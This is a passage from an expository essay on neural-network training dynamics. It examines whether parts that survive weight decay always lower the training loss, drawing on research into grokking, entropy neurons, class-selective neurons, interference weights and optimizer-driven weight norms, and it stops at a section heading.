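In the one-layer case, the memorizing circuit survives and lowers the training loss, as the balance identity requires, but it also pushes predictions on new pairs towards wrong answers.

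Varma and colleagues derived several predictions and tested them on small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained with AdamW. A memorizing circuit must store something for every new training pair, so its efficiency should fall as the dataset grows. The efficiency of a generalizing circuit should stay the same, because it already gets new pairs right. They isolated memorization by training networks on random labels, which leave nothing to generalize. They isolated generalization by training on large datasets and checking that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the known addition algorithm. The weight norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones, although it varied a lot between random starting points.

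There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorizing incurs a smaller weight penalty than adding. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to add perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the pairs. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The critical size was almost the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this, because λ multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally and doesn't change which penalty is smaller.

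Near the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the network's output. In 200 runs trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new pairs, 83% in one case. This is weaker evidence because the theory allows such mixtures but does not require them.

Ungrokking is the most informative of these results for the question about components. The generalizing circuit still gave the right answer on every pair in the smaller training set, so it was lowering the training loss when it began to weaken. Memorization replaced it because memorizing a few pairs took less weight. So a component that lowers the training loss can still disappear if another does the same job with less weight.

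Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had earlier measured this replacement as it happened, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They found that the network represents each number as an angle at a few key frequencies and adds the angles. By removing either those frequencies or everything else from the output, they could track the generalizing and memorizing circuits separately. The generalizing circuit grew gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. The loss on new pairs fell suddenly only in a final phase, which they call cleanup, when the memorizing parts disappeared and the total squared norm of the weights dropped steeply. This is the expected result if weight decay removes redundant parts.

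### Later work on weight norms and grokking

Several newer studies support a link between weight decay and the timing of this change. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight values of the decay strength λ. No run generalized at λ = 0.001 or 0.01, every run did from 0.1 to 1, and none did at 5 because the decay was too strong. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 made the networks generalize about six times sooner.

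The weight norm at which networks generalize can also be nearly constant. In one set of runs in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time taken to generalize varied sevenfold. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a larger spread, 14.5%, across five models with different architectures but equal width. These results fit a theory, summarized in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), that a network first fits its training data and then drifts towards the smallest weights that still fit it.

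However, a falling norm may be a consequence of generalization rather than its cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises this objection and notes that shrinking the weights also makes each update larger relative to them. When the experimenters periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm, networks still generalized quickly and consistently, which the paper attributes to the relative size of the updates. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that grokking can occur even with no weight decay and a rising norm, so a shrinking norm is not necessary for generalization. The account by Varma and colleagues is better supported as an explanation of which circuit comes to dominate when decay is present and training runs for long enough, which is the part relevant here.

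### How many neurons survive

The loss and the decay also compete over individual neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons on addition with p = 31, using Adam with an L2 penalty. They estimated how many neurons were in use in the first hidden layer from the sizes of the neurons' outgoing weights, with a measure that equals 256 if all are the same size. By this measure, almost all the neurons were in use when the network first fitted the training data. The number then fell to about 154 while the network was learning to generalize, and roughly 84 neurons ended with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average.

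Sager and colleagues suspected that these neurons faded because their loss gradients were too weak to counteract the weight decay. To test this, they rescaled the gradients of the first layer's incoming weights so that every neuron's gradient had the same length but kept its direction. The number of neurons in use rose to 254. The network still used the same addition algorithm, and its training loss stayed within a few percent of the original, but its accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

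This is good evidence that survival depends on the loss gradient being strong enough relative to the decay. Survival may also be only weak evidence that a neuron is needed, because about 100 extra neurons survived with no real improvement in the training loss.

At a stationary point, a neuron's incoming weights satisfy w = −g̃/λ, where g̃ is the neuron's rescaled gradient. The weights therefore still point opposite to the true gradient, and their marginal contribution is still positive. In ordinary training, a large norm goes with a large marginal contribution, but the rescaling gives every neuron's incoming weights the same norm, so the norm no longer distinguishes between neurons.

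### Looking for important neurons by their size

Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the largest neurons in a language model might be a good place to look for important functions. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined these neurons in a replication of GPT-2 medium, which has 98,304 neurons. They reasoned that large neurons matter because "they come at a higher cost".

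When five copies of the model were trained from different random weights, 1,253 neurons in one copy had close counterparts in the others that responded to the same inputs. These recurring neurons typically had larger weights than others in the same layer. A neuron that appears in all five copies is unlikely to be an accident of one starting point, though it could be a side effect that all five runs share.

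Most of the largest neurons were relatively uninteresting and mainly responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. They could still be useful, since Gurnee and colleagues also found that attention heads often turn off by directing all their attention to that marker, and these neurons might support this. But the researchers' search found no clear function for them.

The exception was the neuron with the 15th largest norm, which is in the last layer. Neurons in that layer can affect the prediction only through the logits, but this one's direct effect on the logits varied less from word to word than that of any other neuron in the model. It added nearly the same amount to every word's logit, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. The neuron therefore appeared to do nothing, despite adding a large weight decay penalty.

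A neuron can make a language model less confident in its top prediction through layer normalization. Before computing its logits, the model takes the vector that holds the combined output of all its layers, subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into logits. If a neuron adds a large amount in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, it barely changes the logits directly. But it increases the standard deviation, so the normalization shrinks everything else in the vector and the logits move closer together. The most likely word stays the same, but its probability falls.

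Less confident predictions can lower the average loss. If the only two candidate words have logits of 4 and 0, and the neuron halves these to 2 and 0, the probability of the likelier word falls from 98% to 88%.

| | Loss without the neuron | Loss with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred word is right | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Preferred word is wrong | 4.02 | 2.13 |

The neuron lowers the average loss if the model is wrong in more than about 5% of such cases, though it would still raise the loss on most individual examples.

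Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea by fixing the neuron's activity at various levels. Higher activity greatly increased the standard deviation and the entropy of the predictions (a measure of their uncertainty) but hardly changed the rank of the correct word. A neuron in the layer below, with almost exactly opposite output weights, made the predictions more certain.

For comparison, Gurnee and colleagues used 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those in the top tenth by norm. A large neuron would change the standard deviation more than a small one anyway, so this comparison does not separate the effects of size and direction. Fixing the activity also shows what the neuron can do rather than what it normally does, and the researchers noticed that raising the activity sometimes reduced the uncertainty.

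### Separating direct effects from effects through normalization

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied such neurons, called entropy neurons, on ordinary text. They compared six in GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons from the same model. They replaced each neuron's activity with its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated this with the divisor in the final normalization held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect. The total and direct effects were about the same for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

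The unembedding matrix converts GPT-2 small's final 768-dimensional vector into logits, but about a dozen directions in that vector have almost no influence on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

The pattern also appeared in other model families. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, and for 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

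The comparison between total and direct effects does not show whether entropy neurons lower the training loss, because Stolfo and colleagues took the absolute value of the change in loss on each word before averaging. A neuron that always made predictions worse would score as highly as one that always improved them. Their study of a single neuron in GPT-2 small is more useful. They reset the neuron's activity to its average whenever it rose above that level. This slightly lowered the loss where the model had been right and greatly raised it where the model had been confidently wrong. In text that repeats itself, where the model is usually very confident, the same intervention reduced the entropy by up to 70%. The changes in loss are the kind of trade in the table above, and they make it plausible that the neuron lowers the average loss.

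In this case, researchers used the high-norm heuristic to find a function that they would have missed with the usual method of reading a neuron's effect directly off its output weights. The large weights also make sense, because a neuron has to add a lot to a vector that already contains the output of every layer in order to change that vector's standard deviation. But the size of the weights was only a reason to run the experiments that established the function.

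### Removing layer normalization

If entropy neurons act through normalization, they should stop working when the normalization is removed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the standard deviation in GPT-2's normalization layers with a constant, one layer at a time, and kept training the model so that it could adjust. For GPT-2 medium this took 500 training steps. As a control, they gave another copy the same amount of training without changing its normalization.

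They then replaced the activity of the three strongest entropy neurons in each version with its average.

- In the original model, the loss rose for each of the three neurons. Here the sign is known, so this is direct evidence that their variation from word to word lowers the loss.
- In the control, the effect was much smaller than in the original, so further training alone had already weakened the neurons' role.
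- In the model without normalization, the effect vanished.

The model without normalization was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues think that losing the entropy neurons is only part of the reason. The model's loss on held-out text was only slightly higher than the control's, at 2.76 compared with 2.74. After a little retraining, then, a model can do almost as well without whatever the entropy neurons contribute through normalization.

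The altered model also provides a counterexample to the heuristic. Baroni and colleagues used high weight norm as one of their two criteria for finding entropy neurons, and the same three neurons ranked highest in all three versions of the model. So after the change, the model contained three neurons that had large weights but whose variation no longer affected the loss. Their weights were large because of what the neurons had done before the change. Weight decay had had little time to shrink them, since 500 steps at the typical rate of 0.003% per step mentioned earlier would reduce a weight by only about 1.5%.

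Large weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in several newer models and found that those in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons, so a search for the largest neurons would probably have missed them. They therefore dropped weight size as a criterion and selected neurons by the direction of their output weights. Disabling the 12 neurons they selected this way in Phi-1.5 changed whether the model relied on its prompt or on its stored knowledge, and did so more often than disabling almost any of 100 random sets of the same size.

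## The case that trained networks keep leftovers and harmful connections

When Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2, three neurons lost their effect. Those leftovers came from a deliberate change to the network, but Saphra thinks that ordinary training produces leftovers too, and that researchers who look only at the finished network have trouble recognizing them.

In her 2023 essay for The Gradient, she compares such researchers to naturalists before Darwin, who explained each trait of an animal with a story about its purpose. A structure's history may suggest a different explanation. Some structures are vestigial, meaning they had a function early in training and lost it, and others are side effects that never had one. Some are stepping stones to later structures, as light-sensitive cells were to the eye, and some stay weak because a competing structure does the same job.

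Saphra expects leftovers because early training differs from late training. Language models first behave like n-gram models, which predict the next word from the previous few words, and later learn longer-range linguistic patterns. A structure that helped early in training might remain in the finished network even though it no longer helps.

In her view, switching a structure off at the end of training doesn't settle the matter, because it puts the network in a state that never occurred during training, which may itself cause the errors that follow. She adds in the Quanta Magazine interview that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so switching it off could ruin the model's French for reasons largely unrelated to the language. She proposes examining checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training, to see whether a structure and an ability appear together.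 In one kind of language model, for example, a certain internal structure formed just before the model improved at difficult grammar. She concedes that some functions are clear from the finished network alone, and that causal claims need interventions.

Little of this contradicts the balance identity. Saphra asks why a structure developed and what it is for, whereas the identity describes how slightly changing the structure's strength at the end of training affects the loss. A structure could have lost its main function and still lower the training loss a little. The two views conflict only if some structures survive weight decay near convergence without lowering the loss at all, so the question is whether any known examples do this.

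### Class-selective neurons

Saphra's most frequent example is a neuron that responds mainly to one class of image. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this selectivity with an index. They took a neuron's average response to the class that excites it most, subtracted its average response to all other classes, and divided by the sum of the two. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

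They then added a term to the training loss that penalized selectivity. In a network trained on small photographs, accuracy on test images rose from 51.57% to 53.60% as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. In a second network, trained on a different dataset, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not change accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

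This is the evidence behind the remark that selective neurons may hold a model back, and it concerns accuracy on new images rather than the training loss. The experiment produced networks whose neurons had broader responses, without removing any neurons, so their success doesn't show what selective neurons contribute in a network that has them. Leavitt and Morcos chose the penalty partly because removing single neurons can mislead in the opposite direction. If several neurons do the same job, removing any one of them has little effect.

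In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks develop class-selective neurons if they can work without them. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, for 90 epochs. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, dropped over the next few and then levelled off well above zero.

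The early peak in selectivity mattered for accuracy. When Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity from the start of training, accuracy was lower on both the training images and new ones, and it never recovered while the penalty stayed on. When they began the penalty after one epoch or later, the network was almost as accurate as with no penalty. They suspect that the network is close to linear at first, so later layers can use class information from early layers directly, as a crude shortcut.

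They also silenced neurons in the trained network, either at random or starting with the most selective. Silencing the selective neurons did less damage than silencing random ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last group of layers, as one would expect so close to the output. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, interpret the study as showing that selective neurons are "a vestigial remnant of early training".

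The history is convincing, at least for this kind of network. It is less clear that the neurons are useless at the end. A neuron can still make a positive contribution even if removing it does less damage than removing a random one. The selectivity index also ignores how strongly a neuron responds. If all of a neuron's responses shrank to a hundredth of their size, its index would stay the same, so the most selective neurons might include many whose responses have almost disappeared.

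The training settings make completely idle leftovers unlikely. Ranadive and colleagues used a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries most of each update over to the next step, which multiplies the long-run effect of the decay by ten, to 0.01% per step. At that rate, a weight with no effect on the loss halves in about 7,000 steps, or 1.4 epochs, while the learning rate stays at 0.1. A weight that stayed idle from the first epoch to the ninetieth would therefore have ended up far smaller than it started.

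Something must therefore have kept restoring any selective neurons that stayed strong. If it was the average gradient of the loss, strengthening those neurons slightly would have lowered the training loss. It could also have been minibatch noise, which the next section discusses, especially since ResNet-50 normalizes the output of its layers, which weakens the link between a weight's size and its usefulness. A simple, direct test would be to scale up each selective neuron by 1% at the end of training and record whether the training loss falls.

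### A stepping stone that stays in use

The clearest case of a stepping stone comes from Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a small two-layer transformer to label drawings of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two labeled drawings, followed by a third from the same class as one of them. The network could find the matching drawing and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning. It could also memorize the labels, because every class kept the same label throughout training.

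Copying from the matching drawing appeared first and later faded. The hybrid strategy that replaced it uses a memorized link between the third drawing and its label, but works only if that label appears somewhere in the prompt. Both strategies relied on the same attention heads in the second layer. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, each checkpoint behaved much as it had with its original weights. The change was in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous item in the prompt to attending to the current one.

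The finished network depends on its two-layer arrangement, even though a single-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy and the arrangement therefore looks inherited from the earlier strategy. Removing the first layer's contribution to the content that the second layer copies reduced accuracy on a test of the hybrid strategy from 98.7% to 59.3%, where guessing gives 50%. Training history explains why the network has this part, but the part still lowers the loss given the rest of the network. Weight B in the earlier example, which only corrected a side effect of weight A, was useful in the same way.

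Weight decay can also affect which strategy a network keeps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that applying weight decay to the layers thought to store memorized information made in-context learning fade less. This resembles the competition between the two circuits for modular addition.

### How harmful connections arise

None of these examples clearly raises the training loss. Researchers studying superposition have found better candidates and measured the harm directly.

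A layer that outputs 256 numbers can keep at most 256 features fully separate, by giving each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. Networks often represent many more features than that by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, which is called superposition. The drawback is that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

To find out how one feature directly affects another, researchers multiply the matrices between them. Each entry of the product is called a virtual weight. When features share dimensions, some virtual weights connect unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these connections, called interference weights, in very small networks.

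A network with two trained weights is enough to show how they arise. It receives two inputs, of which one is 1 and the other is 0, and must reproduce both, but everything has to pass through a single number h:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with outputs w₁h and w₂h.

The virtual weight from input j to output i is wᵢwⱼ. Ideally, each input would affect its own output with a virtual weight of 1 and the other output with a virtual weight of 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the average over the two possible inputs is

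L = ¼[(1 − w₁²)² + (1 − w₂²)² + 2(w₁w₂)²].

If λ is 0.1, the regularized loss is lowest wherever w₁² + w₂² = 0.9. One such point has both weights at about 0.671, which makes all four virtual weights 0.45.

| Change to the network | Training loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.253 |
| One cross-connection set to zero | 0.202 |
| Both cross-connections set to zero | 0.151 |
| Trained weight w₁ set to zero | 0.326 |

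Each cross-connection is harmful, since removing it alone would lower the training loss. Gradient descent can't remove it, because w₁w₂ is zero only if w₁ or w₂ is zero, and then the network loses one of its inputs. But both trained weights are useful, since removing either one raises the loss. Each has a marginal contribution of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, as the balance identity requires.

So harmful virtual weights can exist at a global minimum of the regularized loss, with weight decay switched on. (They are avoidable in this example. Setting w₁ to 0.949 and w₂ to 0 gives the same regularized loss with no cross-connection, at the price of ignoring the second input.)

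The simplest network that Olah and colleagues studied has the same form, with a ReLU and a bias at the output. It represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, so its 2,000 trained weights produce 10,000 virtual weights. Superposition is worthwhile here because each feature is active only 2% of the time, so features are rarely active together and rarely interfere.

Two copies trained from different random starts had similar useful virtual weights but different interference weights. In a second design, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a set of connections to learn, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so a large virtual weight could be either.

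Olah and colleagues stopped training some of these networks early because the results then looked more like those from real language models. Interference weights also appeared in the versions they trained to convergence, but in more regular patterns. They describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) have since provided some independent support in *Matryoshka Attribution*. They built a close copy of the second design and scored its virtual weights by importance. The network had a lower loss with only the higher-scoring weights left in place than it did when intact, so the interference weights were harmful as a group as well as individually.

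### Virtual weights in a one-layer language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for the same thing in a network trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). All its parts pass information to each other through a vector of 256 numbers.

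Each of the model's neurons responds to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gave about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of trained parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model makes the same predictions as the original.

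They scored virtual weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when a virtual weight is set to zero, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. This is the removal effect, applied to a virtual weight instead of a trained component. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. If a is the list of a weight's effects on the output scores and p the list of predicted probabilities, then

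effectiveness = ½ × the average over the text of Var_p(a),

where Var_p is the variance with each token weighted by its probability. This approximates how far the predicted probabilities would move if the weight disappeared.

The two measures are easiest to understand for a weight that adds an amount c to the score of a single token. If the model gives that token probability p, removing the weight changes the loss by

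log(1 − p(1 − e^(−c))) when the token is wrong, and by that amount plus c when it is right.

With c = 2 and p = 1%, removal lowers the loss by about 0.009 when the token is wrong and raises it by 1.99 when the token is right. So the weight helps on average if the token is right more than about once in 230 cases. If p is 0.01%, the harm in the wrong cases is 100 times smaller, and so is the effectiveness.

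A large virtual weight can therefore point to a token while barely raising the loss, if the rest of the model already makes that token very unlikely. Turner and colleagues found an example in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model receives as several tokens. After the token "IN" the correct continuation is "E", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output raises the score of "utions". In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" enough that the harm is small. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", which point to plausible continuations in capital letters.

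In general, the size of a virtual weight was not a reliable guide to whether it was helpful. The largest virtual weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful and made obvious sense. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, some of the largest pointed to tokens in Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful.

To see how common harmful weights are, Turner and colleagues randomly sampled 7,765 virtual weights and averaged the helpfulness of each over a billion tokens. Of these weights, 47.6% had positive helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% had negative helpfulness, although many of the negative values were too close to zero for the sign to be certain.

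The harm was much smaller than the help, with the positive values in the sample adding up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones. In another sample, chosen to include more of the extremes, the weights with the largest effects were all helpful, and in each family of connections the largest helpful effect was at least ten times the largest harmful one. One would expect this from gradient descent, because a connection that did a lot of damage would produce a large gradient on the matrices behind it, whereas one that almost never affects the output produces hardly any.

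Removing the least effective virtual weights had little effect on the model's loss on new text, which was 3.38 nats per token before any removal. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Most connections between interpretable units in this model are therefore close to irrelevant, and a sizeable minority are slightly harmful. But tens of millions are helpful. When Turner and colleagues kept only the most effective 1% of connections, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

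### What counts as a component

The weight from "IN" to "utions" does not refute the claim that every surviving component lowers the training loss, because a virtual weight is not a component in the sense of the balance identity. The identity covers subsets of the network's own parameters, which weight decay shrinks and gradient descent can change individually. A virtual weight is a product of matrices that many other virtual weights share, so it adds no term of its own to the penalty, and no update can change it alone. Turner and colleagues make a similar point when they note that deleting one virtual weight corresponds to no edit of the original parameters.

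The identity does apply to the 256 trained numbers that represent the token "IN". These numbers generate 4,096 direct virtual weights to the output scores, along with many other virtual weights, and scaling up the 256 numbers scales all of these weights together. At a stationary point with weight decay, a slight increase in scale must lower the training loss overall, but the identity puts no condition on any single virtual weight.

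In the network with two inputs, the useful virtual weights push w₁ up with a force of 0.369, and the harmful ones push it down with a force of 0.302. The difference, 0.067, balances the decay. A trained weight can therefore be useful on balance even though most of its benefit offsets harm it does elsewhere.

The language model also didn't meet the conditions for the identity. Turner and colleagues trained it with Adam and without weight decay, and used a projection step to keep the size of the weights fixed, so idle weights didn't have their usual tendency to shrink. The training loss was still falling when they stopped. Their results are good evidence that trained transformers contain harmful connections, but they can't show whether harmful parts survive weight decay near convergence.

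Using trained parameters as the unit has a drawback. Individual neurons and matrix entries take part in many computations at once, which is why researchers turned to features and virtual weights. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which a model's high-level mechanisms stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the neurons that carried them out kept changing. They conclude that a single neuron is often the wrong level of description. If they are right, a guarantee that every neuron lowers the loss applies to units that may not mean much by themselves.

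The first real disagreement is therefore over what "component" means. If it means a set of trained parameters, interference weights are not a counterexample, and the stepping stone in the handwriting task is a useful part that developed in an unusual way. If it means any structure a researcher can identify in a network, the claim is false, and the two-input example proves this even for a fully converged network with weight decay. A strong connection between two interpretable features is not evidence that the connection is useful.

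We don't yet know how much harm survives in a network that meets the conditions. An experiment could test this by training the same one-layer model with weight decay until the regularized loss stops falling, then repeating the measurements of helpfulness. It could also measure the effects of slightly scaling up and of removing each trained component, such as a token vector, neuron or attention head. The balance identity predicts that slightly scaling up any component subject to decay lowers the training loss. If removing many of them nonetheless lowered that loss, Saphra's warning would apply even under the conditions most favourable to the opposing argument. If the share of harmful virtual weights fell to almost nothing, most of those that Turner and colleagues found would be products of unfinished training without decay.

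The closest evidence suggests that weight decay makes some interference useful instead of eliminating it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which words from a 10,000-word vocabulary occur in a passage. Because related words tend to occur together, interference between them can help the network reconstruct them. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better when it received the surrounding words too than when it received the word alone.

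Weight decay favours this arrangement because relying on the correlations between words takes smaller weights than keeping each word distinct and filtering out the interference with a ReLU. Keeping words distinct requires a squared norm of about 1 per word, or 10,000 for the whole vocabulary, while relying on correlations requires about 1 per dimension, or 800 in a network with 800 dimensions. In networks of that size, Prieto and colleagues found that related words formed clear clusters with weight decay and much weaker ones without it. Even with weight decay, some harmful interference remained, and the networks still relied on the ReLU to suppress words that fitted the context but were absent from the passage.

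## The case that weight size reflects the optimizer

Both sides so far explain why part of a network keeps its size by its effect on the training loss, past or present. Research on optimizers offers another explanation. Training moves the weights in small, noisy steps, and the noise alone tends to increase their norm, while weight decay reduces it. These two effects can balance and hold the norm steady, whether or not the weights lower the training loss.

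### Weights whose scale does not affect the loss

The clearest cases are layers followed directly by normalization. Doubling the layer's weights doubles its output, but the normalization then divides by twice as much, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before. Such weights are scale-invariant, which means that for every positive number s,

L(sw) = L(w).

Because the loss doesn't change with s, its slope in s is zero. At s = 1 that slope is w · ∇L, so

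w · ∇L = 0.

At every point in training, the gradient is at right angles to the weights, so their marginal contribution is exactly zero.

With weight decay, scale-invariant weights have no nonzero stationary point, because the balance identity would require λ‖w‖² = 0. The only solution is w = 0, where the normalization divides zero by zero. Li, Wang and Yu (2022) point out in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* that the regularized loss also has no minimum, because shrinking the weights without changing their direction always lowers it.

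Kosson and colleagues note that batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers, makes each neuron's incoming weights scale-invariant, whereas layer normalization does this only for a layer's weights as a whole. The class-selective neurons discussed earlier were in ResNet-50, which uses batch normalization, so scaling up their incoming weights by 1% would not change the loss. The test proposed for them must therefore scale each neuron's output after the normalization.

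Layer normalization can make a whole layer scale-invariant, in which case the marginal contributions of its neurons must add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, some are negative, and making those neurons slightly stronger would raise the loss. Those neurons may still be necessary, even if they are too strong relative to their neighbours.

### How the norm settles

A step at right angles to the weights always makes them longer. By Pythagoras' theorem,

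‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

For example, a step of length 1 at right angles to a weight vector of length 10 gives a vector of length √101, or about 10.05. The direction of the step makes no difference, as long as it is at right angles. Meanwhile, decay reduces the squared norm by about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step. The two changes cancel when

‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ/η).

For scale-invariant weights, this balance corrects itself. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so small weights take larger steps and grow, and large weights do the opposite. Minibatch noise keeps the gradients from vanishing, so the norm stays above zero. Li and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the norm settles at a value proportional to (η/λ)^¼.

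In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) checked the predicted ratio of gradient norm to weight norm on a ResNet-50 trained with SGD for 100 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The formula gives 0.045. The layers started with different ratios, quickly converged to this one and stayed there. At a stationary point, the average gradient would be the same size as the decay term, which is only 0.0001 times the norm of the weights. The minibatch gradients were about 450 times as large as that, and the weight norm stayed steady only because they pointed at right angles to the weights.

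In a language model with 120 million parameters, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training. Defazio explains this with the same formula, since √(2λ/η) rises as the learning rate schedule lowers η. Reducing the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate removed most of the increase and lowered the loss.

### The general norm balance

Most weights are not exactly scale-invariant, so their updates may also have a consistent component along the weights. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, derive a balance that includes this component. Let R be the norm of the weights and ηu the length of each update. Let c be the average cosine of the angle between the update and the weights, which is positive if the updates tend to point outwards. The squared norm then changes at each step by about

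−2ηλR² + 2ηcuR + η²u².

The first term comes from decay and the second from the consistent push outwards. The third is the lengthening that any step causes, even one at right angles. Setting the sum to zero and solving for R gives the equilibrium norm:

R = u[c + √(c² + 2ηλ)] / (2λ).

If c is close to zero, R is about u√(η/2λ), and noise offsets the weight decay. If c is large, R is about cu/λ, and a consistent push offsets it. Dividing the balance by 2ηλR² shows that the consistent push offsets a share cu/(λR) of the decay and the noise offsets the rest.

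The table uses typical language model settings, η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1.

| Average cosine c | Equilibrium norm R, as a multiple of u | Share from the consistent push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 0.0027 | 0.055 | 50% |
| 0.008 | 0.096 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 0.503 | 99% |

The two regimes meet where c = √(2ηλ), which is about 0.008 here. An update with this cosine is within half a degree of a right angle, so even a very slight tendency to point outwards can largely determine the norm.

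For SGD without momentum, the balance can be written in terms of the marginal contribution. The update is then minus the minibatch gradient, so cuR is on average the marginal contribution, and

marginal contribution = λ‖w‖² − (η/2) × (average squared length of the minibatch gradient).

This is the balance identity with a correction for noise. A component can keep its norm with a marginal contribution of zero if the noise term equals λ‖w‖², and with a negative one if the noise term is larger. These cases do not appear in the earlier derivation because it leaves out the jitter of the weights around a stationary point.

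### Momentum can look like a consistent push

Measuring c from individual updates can be misleading, because Adam averages each gradient into roughly the next ten updates. The current update therefore resembles the last few, which are already part of the weights, so it points slightly outwards even if the gradients are pure noise. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this effect. With the settings in the table and β₁ = 0.9, noise alone produces a cosine of about 0.016. Anyone who used that value in the norm balance would wrongly attribute 95% of the upkeep to a consistent push.

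Kosson and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the effect of each minibatch gradient on all later updates. If the gradients are random, a vector of n weights trained with AdamW then has an equilibrium norm of

√(ηn/2λ).

For a neuron with 768 incoming weights, this is about 1.07 at the same settings. The formula contains nothing about what the neuron does.

Momentum also helps to explain an experiment by Chou that seems to contradict the account based on right angles. Chou trained a small vision transformer for 90 epochs with a version of AdamW that rescaled the weights after every step to cancel the lengthening caused by the part of the update at right angles to them. If that lengthening keeps the weights from shrinking, cancelling it should make them smaller. But the weight norms hardly changed, and accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% for ordinary AdamW. When gradients are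 random and β₁ = 0.9, however, the part at right angles produces only about 5% of the growth. The other 95% comes from the overlap between successive updates, which Chou's version left in place. The experiment is evidence against a simple geometric explanation, but the norm could still come from noise.

The general result also holds without right angles. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that the geometric argument does not apply to Muon, a newer optimizer that normalizes each update matrix as a whole. The derivation by Wen and colleagues does cover Muon, because it depends only on the length of the updates and how similar successive updates are.

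### Comparing real training with random gradients

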